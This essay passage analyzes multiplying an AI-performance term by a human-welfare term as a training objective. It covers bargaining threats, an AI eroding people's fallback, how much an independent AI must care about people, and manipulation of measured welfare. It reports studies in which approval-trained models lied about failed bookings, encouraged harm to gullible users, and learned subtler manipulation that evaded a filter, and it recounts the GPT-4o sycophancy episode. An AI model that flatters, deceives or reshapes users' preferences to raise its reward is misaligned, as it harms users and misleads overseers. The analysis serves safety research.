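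*Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* gives an example of how much moving the disagreement point can change the outcome. Two players, Alice and Bob, get 3 each if they look after their own interests and could get 4 each by cooperating. With the payoffs of 3 as the disagreement point, Nash's rule selects (4, 4). But Bob also has a spiteful option that would leave Alice with −3 and himself with 2. If he commits to using it if bargaining fails, the disagreement point becomes (−3, 2), and the product of gains is highest when Alice gets 2.5 and Bob gets 4.75. Alice then gets less than the 3 she would have had without bargaining, even though Bob never carries out his threat.

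Bob's commitment to his threat is the weak point, because if talks fail he would rather take his 3 than accept 2 to spite Alice. Nash saw this and assumed an umpire who enforces threats, because "to execute the threat will not be something A would want to do". Without such an umpire, Alice could reasonably ignore the threat.

Some writers go further and argue that rational agents shouldn't give in to coercion at all. The forum post *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions?? (3/2)* points out that the other side adopts a harmful fallback only because it knows you will split the gains starting from that fallback. If it knew you would refuse, it would have no reason to make the threat. This is a good argument for designing AI systems that don't reward threats, but it depends on the refusal being credible, and that may be as hard to achieve as making the threat credible.

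Threats don't always need an umpire to enforce them, either. Abreu and Pearce (2015), in *A Dynamic Reinterpretation of Nash Bargaining With Endogenous Threats*, apply similar reasoning to indefinitely continuing relationships in which the parties can sign contracts. They find that enforcing threats is much less of a problem there than in Nash's one-off setting. People and AI systems will probably deal with each other many times, so Nash's theory of threats may fit them better than the objection about bluffing suggests.

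### Eroding the fallback

An AI trained on a product could have a reason to weaken people's fallback without ever threatening anyone. Suppose people get a share x of some resource and the AI gets the rest. If people would have d without the AI, and the objective counts only their gain over that, it is

(1 − x)(x − d)

This is highest at x = (1 + d)/2, halfway between d and 1, and its value there is ((1 − d)/2)².

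| Human fallback, d | Human share, x | Highest value of the objective |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.0625 |
| 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.16 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| −0.2 | 0.4 | 0.36 |

Cutting the fallback d from 0.2 to 0 lowers people's share from 0.6 to 0.5 and raises the objective from 0.16 to 0.25. An AI that can affect d therefore scores higher by lowering what people would have without it, and it also gives them less. The score is higher still if d is negative, which means that people would lose something they already have if they turned the AI down.

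This can happen without any hostility. The developer of a navigation assistant might measure H as how well people get around with it minus how well they do without it. Suppose they score 8 with the assistant and 6 without it at first. After a year of following its directions, they have forgotten the roads and score 8 with it and 4 without it. H has doubled from 2 to 4, although people get around no better than before and are more dependent on the assistant.

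Adding doesn't fix this by itself. If the developer adds (1 − x) and (x − d), the total is 1 − d, which also rises when the fallback d falls. But a developer who adds doesn't need to subtract a fallback, while one who multiplies has to set the zero somewhere, and the most natural place is what people would have without the AI.

The obvious remedy is to freeze d at a level recorded before the system existed. If d stays at 0.2 in the formula, people keep their share of 0.6 even if their real alternatives get worse. A designer can do this with a line of code, but two parties who are actually bargaining can't, because they care about what would happen if they walked away today.

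### People's position before AI and their position in a bargain

Mohseni builds a model around this difference. He argues that bargaining guarantees people only what they would get if it broke down, and that this can be less than they had before AI. His argument challenges the hope that people will do well alongside advanced AI because each side needs the other, whether or not the AI cares about people.

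In the model, people get a share x of one unit of resources and the AI gets the rest. The human payoff is 1 − e^(−sx), where s measures how productively people can use resources. Before AI, people had all the resources and s was 1, so their payoff was 1 − e^(−1), or about 0.63. AI raises s, and if s is 10, people need only a tenth of the resources to be as well off as before.

The AI produces κ (kappa) units of whatever it wants from each unit of resources, so κ stands for its capability. It is fully productive only if people get enough to maintain the labour and infrastructure it relies on. Otherwise it produces a fraction θ (theta) as much. At θ = 0 it depends on people completely, and at θ = 1 it doesn't need them at all.

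If bargaining fails, people lose a fraction δ of what they had before AI. With δ at one half, their disagreement point is about 0.32. The predicted agreement maximizes Nash's product, weighted by bargaining power. The AI's productivity jumps once people get enough to do their work, so the set of possible payoffs may not be convex. Mohseni therefore treats the product as a modelling choice and doesn't claim that Nash's axioms require it.

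He first considers an AI that doesn't care about people at all. It will give them something in return for their cooperation, but never more than the cooperation adds, which is a fraction 1 − θ of the AI's full output. An agreement can leave both sides better off than they would be alone only if people need less than this. With s at 10, that is possible until the AI is about 90 percent independent, if human labour and infrastructure can run on a tenth of the resources or less. Capability doesn't affect this condition, because it raises the AI's gains from cooperating and from working alone by the same factor.

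The two sides may not reach such an agreement even when one exists. As the AI's bargaining power approaches its maximum, people get the higher of their disagreement payoff and the bare amount that keeps them working. If 5 percent of the resources is enough to keep them working, and δ is one half, their payoff is 0.39, well below the 0.63 they had before AI. This holds even if the AI can't produce anything without them. Mohseni tried 16,384 combinations of parameters and found that a mutually beneficial exchange was possible in 62 percent of them, but bargaining produced one in only 37 percent. These figures depend on the parameter ranges he chose and aren't probabilities.

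People also have leverage if they can damage the AI when talks fail. Against a fully independent AI that doesn't care about them, and with s at 10, they would need to be able to destroy more than a tenth of what it could produce with all the resources. This leverage shrinks towards nothing if the AI's output grows while the damage they can do stays the same.

### How much would the AI have to care?

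Once the AI no longer needs people, they stay above their old position only if it cares about them. In the model, the AI puts a weight α on the human payoff and 1 − α on its own output. Suppose it is fully independent and considers leaving people the share x_h that restores their pre-AI payoff, b_H. This costs it κx_h units of output, so it comes out ahead only if

α × b_H > (1 − α) × κx_h

and α therefore has to be above κx_h/(κx_h + b_H). This lower bound doesn't depend on the bargaining rule. Mohseni also derives the exact requirement for an AI with all the bargaining power, which is somewhat higher.

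| Capability, κ | Lower bound on α (s = 10) | Requirement if the AI has all the bargaining power |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.61 | 0.73 |
| 100 | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| 1,000 | 0.994 | 0.996 |

The more the AI could do with the resources people need, the more it has to care about human welfare to leave those resources alone. The level of care required depends on the units of the two payoffs, but in any fixed units it approaches 1 as capability grows. This requirement is harder to meet than it looks if the AI cares only about a measured stand-in for human welfare.

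The result doesn't depend on multiplication. When Mohseni replaced Nash's rule with Kalai and Smorodinsky's or with the egalitarian rule, the median requirement for a largely independent AI was still about 0.96.

Averages can also hide who is above the old baseline. In one example, 5 percent of people control the chips and other supplies that the AI depends on. When the AI is half independent, an alignment of 0.73 keeps average welfare at its pre-AI level, but people outside this elite need an alignment of 0.81 to stay at theirs. An alignment between these values would raise average welfare while leaving 95 percent of people worse off. The gap depends on assuming that most people have less bargaining power than the elite and more to lose from conflict, which seems likely enough.

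### Assumptions and objections

Much of the argument depends on assumptions about how AI will develop. Mohseni assumes that more capable AI will be more independent, have more bargaining power, and be able to do people more harm if talks fail, while the damage people can do will shrink relative to its output. The claim that alignment must approach perfection also depends on the AI having what he calls insatiable goals, meaning that its use for another unit of resources grows without limit compared with people's.

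That last premise has a large effect on the requirement. Among the parameter combinations with high independence, high bargaining power and heavy losses for people from conflict, the median requirement was 0.984 when the value of the AI's goals grew with its capability and 0.511 when it didn't.

One objection is that nature has many lasting partnerships between very unequal partners, such as cells and their mitochondria. Mohseni replies that these last because the stronger partner still needs the weaker one or controls its reproduction. One single-celled organism lost its mitochondria after it acquired another way to perform their function, and the number of horses and mules in the United States collapsed once tractors and motor vehicles replaced them. People could perhaps persist as domesticated animals do, but no one wants that outcome.

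Another objection is that growth will reduce the share of resources needed to support people. He accepts that it will, but says an indifferent AI would still have no reason to leave them those resources, since it could use them itself. He also concedes that if human productivity rises as fast as the AI's capability, the required alignment stops rising. For instance, the lower bound is 0.61 whether both are at 10 or at 1,000. He answers that people need land, food and energy, and that technology can reduce those needs only so far. This is plausible, but it makes the conclusion depend on which of two growth rates is higher, and nobody has measured them.

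An independent AI might also leave people alone, in which case δ is zero and they keep what they had. Mohseni agrees, and says this would end the partnership without making people worse off. But he points out that δ can be positive without violence, because an AI that outbids people for land and power leaves them poorer if they refuse to deal with it.

The last objection is that laws and institutions will protect people whatever the AI's goals are. Mohseni replies that laws work only while breaking them harms whoever breaks them, so they depend on the same leverage he expects to disappear. If a law still binds after that, somebody must be enforcing it. If the enforcer is another AI, its care for people matters, and if the constraint is built into the AI itself, that is a kind of alignment. If AI remains a tool, the outcome depends on how much the people who control it care about everyone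 else. This is his most persuasive reply, but it shows only that someone has to be trustworthy, and societies have long experience making powerful people behave better than they would like to.

The problem is worse when people foresee that their fallback will erode. Mohseni considers two periods, between which people can stop AI development. They stop it if they expect the later bargain to be worse for them than the present one, even when some division of the later gains would benefit both sides. In his example, this waste occurs in 65 percent of possible later situations if the AI doesn't care about people, and in 86 percent if α is 0.8, because the better first bargain gives people more to lose. The waste disappears only when α exceeds about 0.995. A binding promise about future shares would also solve the problem, but people would have to obtain it while they could still credibly threaten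 to stop.

### A bargain or a designer's choice

These results describe what two parties would agree to, but a training objective isn't an agreement. Nash's original theory assumes two highly rational people who are equally skilled at bargaining and fully know each other's tastes. A developer who writes A × H into a reward has no one to bargain with and can set the zeros wherever they do the most good.

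The difference can be large. Take Mohseni's fully independent AI, with s at 10 and no care for people. No division of the resources leaves both sides better off than they would be without each other, so there is no bargain, and with δ at one half people end up with 0.32. Now suppose a designer decides the division by maximizing

κ(1 − x) × (u_H(x) − b_H)

People's payoff is zero at their position before AI. The AI's payoff is zero when it produces nothing, rather than when it gets only what it could seize for itself. The product is highest when people get about 31 percent of the resources, whatever κ is, which gives them a payoff of about 0.95. The AI's power to do without people doesn't affect the division, because the designer left it out of the formula.

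This works only while the designer's objective decides what happens. If training produces an AI with other goals, or the AI becomes able to ignore its developers, the real alternatives available to the AI and to people matter again. The developer also has to measure b_H before the system is in wide use and store the figure where the system can't change it. A company that recalculates "life without our assistant" every year from current users would repeat the problem in the navigation example, where H doubled because people forgot the roads.

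## Raising the measured human term without raising human welfare

The navigation assistant raised H by eroding people's fallback, but an AI can also raise the recorded welfare score directly. Suppose assistant X learns to flatter its users. The flattery interferes slightly with its tasks, so its performance falls from 10 to 9, but users now rate their welfare at 3 instead of 1. Nothing else in their lives has changed, so their true welfare is still 1. The recorded product rises from 10 to 27, above Y's 24, so a developer who relies on the survey ships X. With true welfare in the formula, X would score 9.

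Scale invariance doesn't protect against flattery, because it covers only changes that apply equally to every option, and flattery triples H for X alone. A rule that ignored this increase would also have to ignore an assistant that really tripled its users' welfare.

### When manipulation pays

Suppose some action multiplies the recorded H by m and costs a fraction c of A. The product goes from AH to (1 − c)A × mH, so it rises whenever

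(1 − c)m > 1

A and H cancel out. For X, m is 3 and c is 0.1, so the left side is 2.7. Flattery would still raise X's measured product even if it reduced X's performance by almost two thirds.

A sum rises only if (1 − c)A + mH is more than A + H, which means that

(m − 1)H > cA

Flattery also raises X's score if A and H are added, because X gains 2 points of H and loses only 1 point of A. But if X scored 1,000 on performance, the same flattery would make it lose 100 points of A and still gain only 2 points of H, so the sum would fall.

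| What the developer maximizes | Largest share of A worth giving up to triple H from 1 to 3, if A is 10 | If A is 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | 20% | 0.2% |
| Product | 67% | 67% |
| Minimum | 90% | 99.9% |
| H alone | All of it | All of it |

The same figures apply to an action that really triples people's welfare. If the objective adds the two terms, a very capable AI gains nothing by helping people when doing so lowers its performance by more than a small fraction. Multiplying the terms keeps help worthwhile however capable the AI becomes, which is a large part of the case for multiplying. It also keeps manipulation worthwhile, because the reward depends on the recorded H and not on people's actual welfare. Removing the AI term makes this worse, because the AI then loses no reward if raising the recorded H lowers its performance.

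Adding an exponent to H doesn't separate real gains in welfare from merely measured ones either. With A × H^b, the condition becomes (1 − c)m^b > 1. If a system triples the recorded H, its score still rises as long as it loses less than about 89 percent of its performance at b = 2, or about 42 percent at b = ½. Raising b to protect users therefore also increases the reward for flattering them.

The incentive to inflate ratings is strongest with people who are doing badly. If flattery adds 2 points to anyone's rating, it triples the rating of someone at 1 but raises the rating of someone at 8 by only a quarter. A system scored on the product would therefore gain from flattery even if it reduced performance by almost two-thirds in the first case, or almost one-fifth in the second.

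Whether training produces help or manipulation depends on which raises the product more. If real help doubled X's H and lowered its performance by a tenth, it would multiply the product by 1.8. Flattery that lowers performance by the same amount but triples H would multiply the product by 2.7, so training would still favor flattery.

### Tampering, false beliefs and changed wants

An AI can raise measured welfare in several ways, which call for different remedies. The crudest is to tamper with the measurement, for example by sending the survey only to satisfied users or editing the stored answers. This doesn't change people's opinion of their lives, so a second survey that the AI can't control would expose the tampering.

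Changing people's beliefs is harder to detect. If an assistant tells a customer that it has booked her flight when it hasn't, she will sincerely give it a high rating. She would give the same rating in a second survey that day. She would lower it after reaching the airport, but people don't always find out that an assistant has misled them.

An AI can also change what people want. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) imagine a user, Alice, who asks her assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any later requests for junk food. The assistant, trained to maximize her future satisfaction, learns that soothing her worries about her health works better than encouraging good habits. Alice ends up eating badly and is truly satisfied. Her survey answers are honest, so surveying her again a year later wouldn't reveal a problem.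 Whether she is worse off depends on whether her earlier or later preferences should be the standard. Developers can't treat every change in preferences as harm, because good teachers and therapists also change what people want.

Finally, an AI can leave people wanting the same things but make them content with less.

### People who are easier to satisfy

In the earlier example, people get a share x of a resource and the AI gets the rest, so A = 1 − x. With H = x, maximizing the product gave each side half. Suppose people become easier to satisfy, so that H = 1 − e^(−10x). This curve rises steeply and then flattens, so a tenth of the resource already brings H to 63 percent of its maximum.

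The developer now maximizes (1 − x)(1 − e^(−10x)). At the highest point, the derivative is zero, which means that

10e^(−10x)(1 − x) = 1 − e^(−10x)

Multiplying both sides by e^(10x) and rearranging gives e^(10x) = 11 − 10x, so x is about 0.218. People get about 22 percent of the resource instead of half.

| Human term | People's share | Recorded H | AI term | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
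| 1 − e^(−10x) | 22% | 0.89 | 0.78 | 0.69 |
| 1 − e^(−100x) | 4.6% | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.94 |

Both terms rise as people's share of resources falls, so a developer who watched only the scores would see steady progress. An AI trained on this product has a reason to lower people's expectations, because doing so lets it take more resources while raising their measured welfare. Scale invariance doesn't help, because lower expectations change the shape of the measured welfare curve rather than its units.

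Other ways of combining the terms do no better. With H = 1 − e^(−10x), people get 23 percent under the sum and 17 percent under the minimum. Only a developer who left out the AI term would still give them 100 percent.

A developer can't tell from H alone why people are satisfied quickly. They may always have been like this, or better technology may let them do more with less. In either case, the product's supporters can fairly answer, as before, that these people don't need much. In Mohseni's model, a curve of exactly this form describes people whose resources have become more productive. But the same curve also describes people who have learned to expect little, and the supporters' answer fails for them.

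### Risk aversion and misreporting

This result closely resembles one from bargaining theory. A utility curve that flattens describes someone who is risk-averse. With H = 1 − e^(−10x), a person would rather have a fifth of the resource for certain than an even chance of getting all of it or nothing. In 1981 Kihlstrom, Roth and Schmeidler proved that, under Nash's rule, if we replace one bargainer with another who is more risk-averse but otherwise the same, the opponent gets more.

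Rausser and Simon (2016), in *Nash bargaining and risk aversion*, explain this in terms of percentages. A new bargainer does better than the old one if, at the old agreement, a slightly larger share would raise the new one's utility by a larger percentage than it would raise the old one's. At an even split, 1 percent more of the resource raises utility by 1 percent for someone with H = x, but by only about 0.03 percent for someone with the flattened curve. If the person with the flattened curve gives up some of their share, the product rises, because their utility falls by a much smaller percentage than the other side's rises.

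They also show that the theorem is fragile, because it depends on how people feel about risks that include very bad outcomes, such as a breakdown of talks. A bargainer can be more cautious than another about every other kind of risk and still get a better deal against any opponent. The theorem also assumes that the agreement itself is riskless. In *Risk Aversion and Nash's Solution for Bargaining Games with Risky Outcomes*, Roth and Rothblum (1982) point out that if an agreement could leave someone worse off than no deal, a more risk-averse person needs better terms to accept it. Caution may therefore help people who are bargaining over a risky technology. Osborne likewise found, in a strategic model of bargaining, that someone may gain by seeming more risk-averse than he is.

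In the simple case, though, people gain by seeming hard to satisfy. If people with the flattened curve report that their utility is just x, Nash's rule gives them half the resource instead of 22 percent. Crawford and Varian's *Distortion of preferences and the Nash theory of bargaining* (1979) showed that when two people divide a single good, each does best to report the least risk-averse utility function allowed, whatever the other reports. If both do so, they split the good equally. Sobel's *Distortion of Utilities and the Bargaining Problem* (1981) extended the analysis to several goods by treating the choice of which utility function to report as a game.

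In these models, people can misreport only their own preferences. An AI system may also be able to change the other side's preferences or supply the figures for them. GTAlign's model, for example, writes down the user's payoffs as well as its own. The theorem of Kihlstrom and colleagues implies that the AI's side gets more if the people it deals with become more risk-averse, or if the formula merely describes them that way.

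### What happens when approval is the reward

Few developers can measure welfare, so they often use approval instead. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested the effects of training a model on approval in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They had Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model that already had safety training, talk to users simulated by other language models, which gave each conversation a thumbs up or a thumbs down. They then trained the model to make well-rated replies more likely, and repeated the process until ratings stopped rising.

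In one setting, users asked the model to book something, such as a flight, and the booking tool returned an error that the users couldn't see. Users tended to give bad ratings when the model mentioned the error, so it learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, which changes what the user believes, or to talk the user out of the trip, which changes what the user wants. In political conversations, it learned to agree with even the most extreme opinions. In therapy-like conversations, it learned to encourage people who wanted to use drugs or commit violence.

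The therapy results are more worrying because a few gullible users were enough. When only 2 percent of the simulated users rewarded harmful encouragement, the model learned to recognize them from their descriptions and gave them that encouragement, while giving everyone else sensible advice. This would hardly show up in average scores, and standard tests for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and toxicity showed no difference from the original model.

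The researchers also found that, in its written reasoning, the model nearly always justified harmful advice as being for the user's own good. This is a bad sign for any objective that relies on a model's own estimate of the user's welfare.

Williams and colleagues simulated these users and concede that some of the feedback was unrealistic, but they found the same pattern in Google's Gemma 2 models, including one with 27 billion parameters. A real case followed within months. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that flattered users, validated their doubts and urged them towards impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes this and other changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting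 sycophancy.

Some of OpenAI's expert testers thought the model seemed slightly off. The company released it anyway because users in a trial had liked it, and began to withdraw it three days later. The trial couldn't have shown whether the testers were right, because it measured much the same kind of approval that the training had rewarded.

### Measurements from 2026

More recently, in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) tested how strongly approval favours flattery. They took factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer. For each question, they generated 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored them all with public reward models, which predict human approval. On roughly 30 to 40 percent of the questions, the replies that agreed had the higher average score.

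They then had a model write several replies to each question and kept the one with the highest score. Optimizing harder, by choosing from more replies, increased sycophancy on questions where the reward favoured agreement and reduced it on the others.

Their theory also shows how a product would behave as a reward. In an idealized form of training, the probability of each reply is multiplied by e^(βr), where r is its reward and β is the strength of training, and then rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose a tenth of X's replies flatter the user, and β is 1. With √(AH) as the reward, flattering replies score √27, or 5.20, and the others score √10, or 3.16. The odds of flattery rise by a factor of e^2.03, or about 7.6, and 46 percent of replies end up flattering. If the reward is the ordinary average of A and H, the scores are 6 and 5.5, and about 15 percent of replies end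 up flattering. The product increases flattery more here because H is the lower term, but it would favor a real improvement of the same size just as strongly.

However, human approval may not be the main source of sycophancy. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested three open model families after each stage of training. The models already had at least 92 percent of their later sycophancy scores before any training on preferences, when they had only learned to predict text and imitate example answers. Training on preferences raised the score in four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average. One of the largest increases came after preference training, when a final stage that rewarded verifiably correct answers raised the rate at which OLMo 3 sided with users' opinions from 82 to 94 percent.

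This is consistent with Shapira and colleagues' theory, in which approval can either raise or lower sycophancy. But it means a developer can't fix the problem just by removing approval from H. A model that learned to flatter by imitating people will flatter early in training, and any reward that favors flattery will then reinforce it.

*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta, 2026) distinguishes justified agreement from inappropriate agreement. In three large sets of human preferences, people chose the more agreeable reply more often than the less agreeable one, but only by 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points. Much of this preference was for replies that agreed with users who were right. When a user made an invalid moral claim, raters on the public site Chatbot Arena favoured the more validating reply by 23.4 points, while annotators recruited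 from five countries to represent diverse values slightly favoured the less validating one.

Many developers now use a language model as the judge, as GTAlign did. Bhattacharjee and colleagues wrote some scoring instructions that emphasized values such as empathy and supportiveness, and others that played them down. After 1,000 training steps, a small Llama model agreed inappropriately about 3 percentage points more often when the instructions emphasized these values. The researchers had deliberately picked values likely to cause trouble, and randomly chosen values had effects in both directions. Giving finished models a profile of the user had a larger effect, raising inappropriate agreement by about 7 points across 14 models when the profile came just before the question. Information that helps an assistant serve its users better can therefore also make it more likely to tell them what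 they would like to hear.

Flattery can leave people worse off. Yang and colleagues cite experiments in which sycophantic models made people more dependent and less inclined to act considerately towards others, and misled beginners who were solving problems.

None of these researchers trained a model on a product of performance and welfare, but their results show that common stand-ins for H can be manipulated. A product would reward this manipulation when (1 − c)m > 1. It is still unknown how often a model trained on A × H would find such actions.

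### Measures the AI can't influence

The most direct defence is to measure H in a way that the AI can't affect. For example, an airline's records show whether a booking exists, whatever the customer believes. Williams and colleagues note that paid raters who never talk to the model are also harder to manipulate than users, because the model knows nothing about them individually. But they also cite experiments by Wen and colleagues in which models learned to mislead such raters about factual questions and code.

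Records also cover events better than welfare. A developer can easily check that a flight exists, but usually has to rely on what the traveler says to judge whether the trip was good for her. A developer who relies only on records will have an H that is hard to manipulate but leaves out much of what matters to people.

Developers can also look for manipulation and penalize it. Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest change to the reward that stops training from making a model more sycophantic. If all flattering replies earn one reward and all other replies earn another, the penalty is the gap between the two rewards. For X under the plain product, that is 27 − 10, or 17 points. But the gap grows with A. If X scored 1,000 on performance, flattery would raise the product from 1,000 to 2,700, so the penalty would have to be 1,700. Multiplying would be better here as well, because cutting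 the score of every flattering reply to less than 37 percent (1/2.7) of its original value removes the gain whatever A is.

Either penalty needs a reliable detector, and a model can learn to manipulate people in ways that the detector misses. Williams and colleagues saw this when they used a second language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. The booking assistant stopped lying about its bookings but learned to steer users away from booking at all, which is harder to spot. Adding ordinary safety data did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when it made up three quarters of the training data, though it improved scores on safety tests. A penalty that holds sycophancy at its starting level achieves little if the model was already sycophantic, as the open models were.

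### Waiting longer before judging

After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI said in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. This should help against lies that people eventually discover. Carroll and colleagues give the example of clickbait, which wins attention now but later makes people trust the site less. A system that looks further ahead will avoid the clickbait that a system looking only one step ahead would use.

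The pattern can reverse when a system changes what someone wants. In another of their examples, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories. He hates the first exposure, which scores −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and each later exposure scores 100. A system that plans one step ahead doesn't show him the theories, while one that plans three or more steps ahead does. A longer time horizon can thus give an AI an incentive to change what someone wants.

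### Judging by earlier preferences

If later preferences are suspect, a developer could judge outcomes by the preferences people had at the start. In the resource example, this means keeping H = x in the formula. People then keep half the resource even if the AI has taught them to be content with 22 percent, much as freezing the fallback protected them from its erosion.

Carroll and colleagues show that this can lock people into their existing preferences. If Bob already believed in conspiracy theories when the developer recorded his preferences, the system would keep showing them to him, and would steer him back if he began to change his mind. Updating the record periodically wouldn't necessarily prevent this, because he would probably report the preferences the system had been reinforcing.

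Judging by people's earlier preferences can also lead an AI to change them against their later wishes. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit in which a man wants above all to be a poet, though it wouldn't make him happy. An assistant that judges by his original ambition will push him to become one and keep him at it, even after he comes to dislike his life. The method protects people from having their standards lowered, but it doesn't let them learn from experience.

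### Ignoring or forbidding influence

Another approach is to judge outcomes by the preferences people would have had without the AI. The AI then can't raise its score just by changing what people want, and they can still change their minds in the ordinary way. But nobody can observe those preferences directly, so the developer has to estimate them. The would-be poet's assistant would still make him miserable, because without it he would have kept his ambition. The method also gives no credit to a tutor or therapist for helping people want better things.

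A stricter rule forbids the AI to change preferences at all, which leaves it nothing to do in most of the examples that Carroll and colleagues examine. They propose a more permissive rule that allows influence only if every version of the person the AI could bring about would consider the result at least as good as having no AI. This rule treats a person's possible selves rather like parties to a bargain whose disagreement point is the absence of the AI. Each self has a veto, including any that exist only because of manipulation, so in the conspiracy example the AI can again do nothing. Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives and conclude that each one either permits undesirable influence or is far too cautious.

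One can also try to define the human term without relying on what people actually want. Heitzig and Potham's measure of power counts the goals people could reach, regardless of which goals they have, so persuading someone to want less doesn't raise it. The AI still needs an accurate model of what people can do.

### A ceiling on the human term

A ceiling on H limits how much manipulation can gain, but it mainly protects people who are already doing well. If the survey stops at 10, manipulation can multiply the recorded score by at most 10/H. For someone at 9, this is about 1.11, so manipulation raises the product only if it reduces A by less than 10 percent. For someone at 4, manipulation can raise the product even if it reduces A by almost 60 percent, and for someone at 1, by almost 90 percent.

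A ceiling on H also doesn't stop an AI from reaching it with little effort. In the resource example, H could never rise above 1, and people still lost more than half of their share. If anything, a ceiling gives the AI a target, since the quickest way to a nearly perfect H may be to make people easy to please and then put the remaining effort into A.

### Caring about a stand-in

All of this makes it harder to build an AI that cares enough about people to leave them resources it could use itself. In Mohseni's model, α is the weight that the AI puts on human welfare. Suppose it actually cares about a stand-in, of which only a fraction ψ (psi) tracks human welfare and the rest is a constant. Its payoff is then

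(1 − α) × output + αψ × human welfare + a constant

The AI gets the constant whether or not it reaches an agreement with people, so the constant has no effect on the bargain. Rescaling the other two weights so that they add up to 1 gives an effective alignment of

αψ/(1 − α + αψ)

which is never more than α. Put more simply, the ratio of care for people to care for output shrinks by the factor ψ. An AI with α = 0.9 appears to care nine times as much about people as about its own output. If only a tenth of its stand-in tracks human welfare, the true ratio is 0.9, and its effective alignment is about 0.47.

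| Nominal alignment, α | Effective alignment if half the stand-in tracks welfare | If a tenth does |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.82 | 0.47 |
| 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.91 |
| 0.999 | 0.998 | 0.99 |

In Mohseni's model, a fully independent AI with a capability of 100 and all the bargaining power needed an alignment of about 0.96. An AI that cares about the poorer stand-in for human welfare would need a nominal alignment of about 0.996 to reach that level. An imperfect stand-in makes the requirement harder to meet, whatever units we use for the two payoffs.

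Even this formula is optimistic about manipulation, because Mohseni assumes the rest of the stand-in for human welfare is constant. If the AI can raise the rest by flattering people or lowering their expectations, it can satisfy its apparent concern for them without giving them anything, and the formula overstates how much its care is worth.
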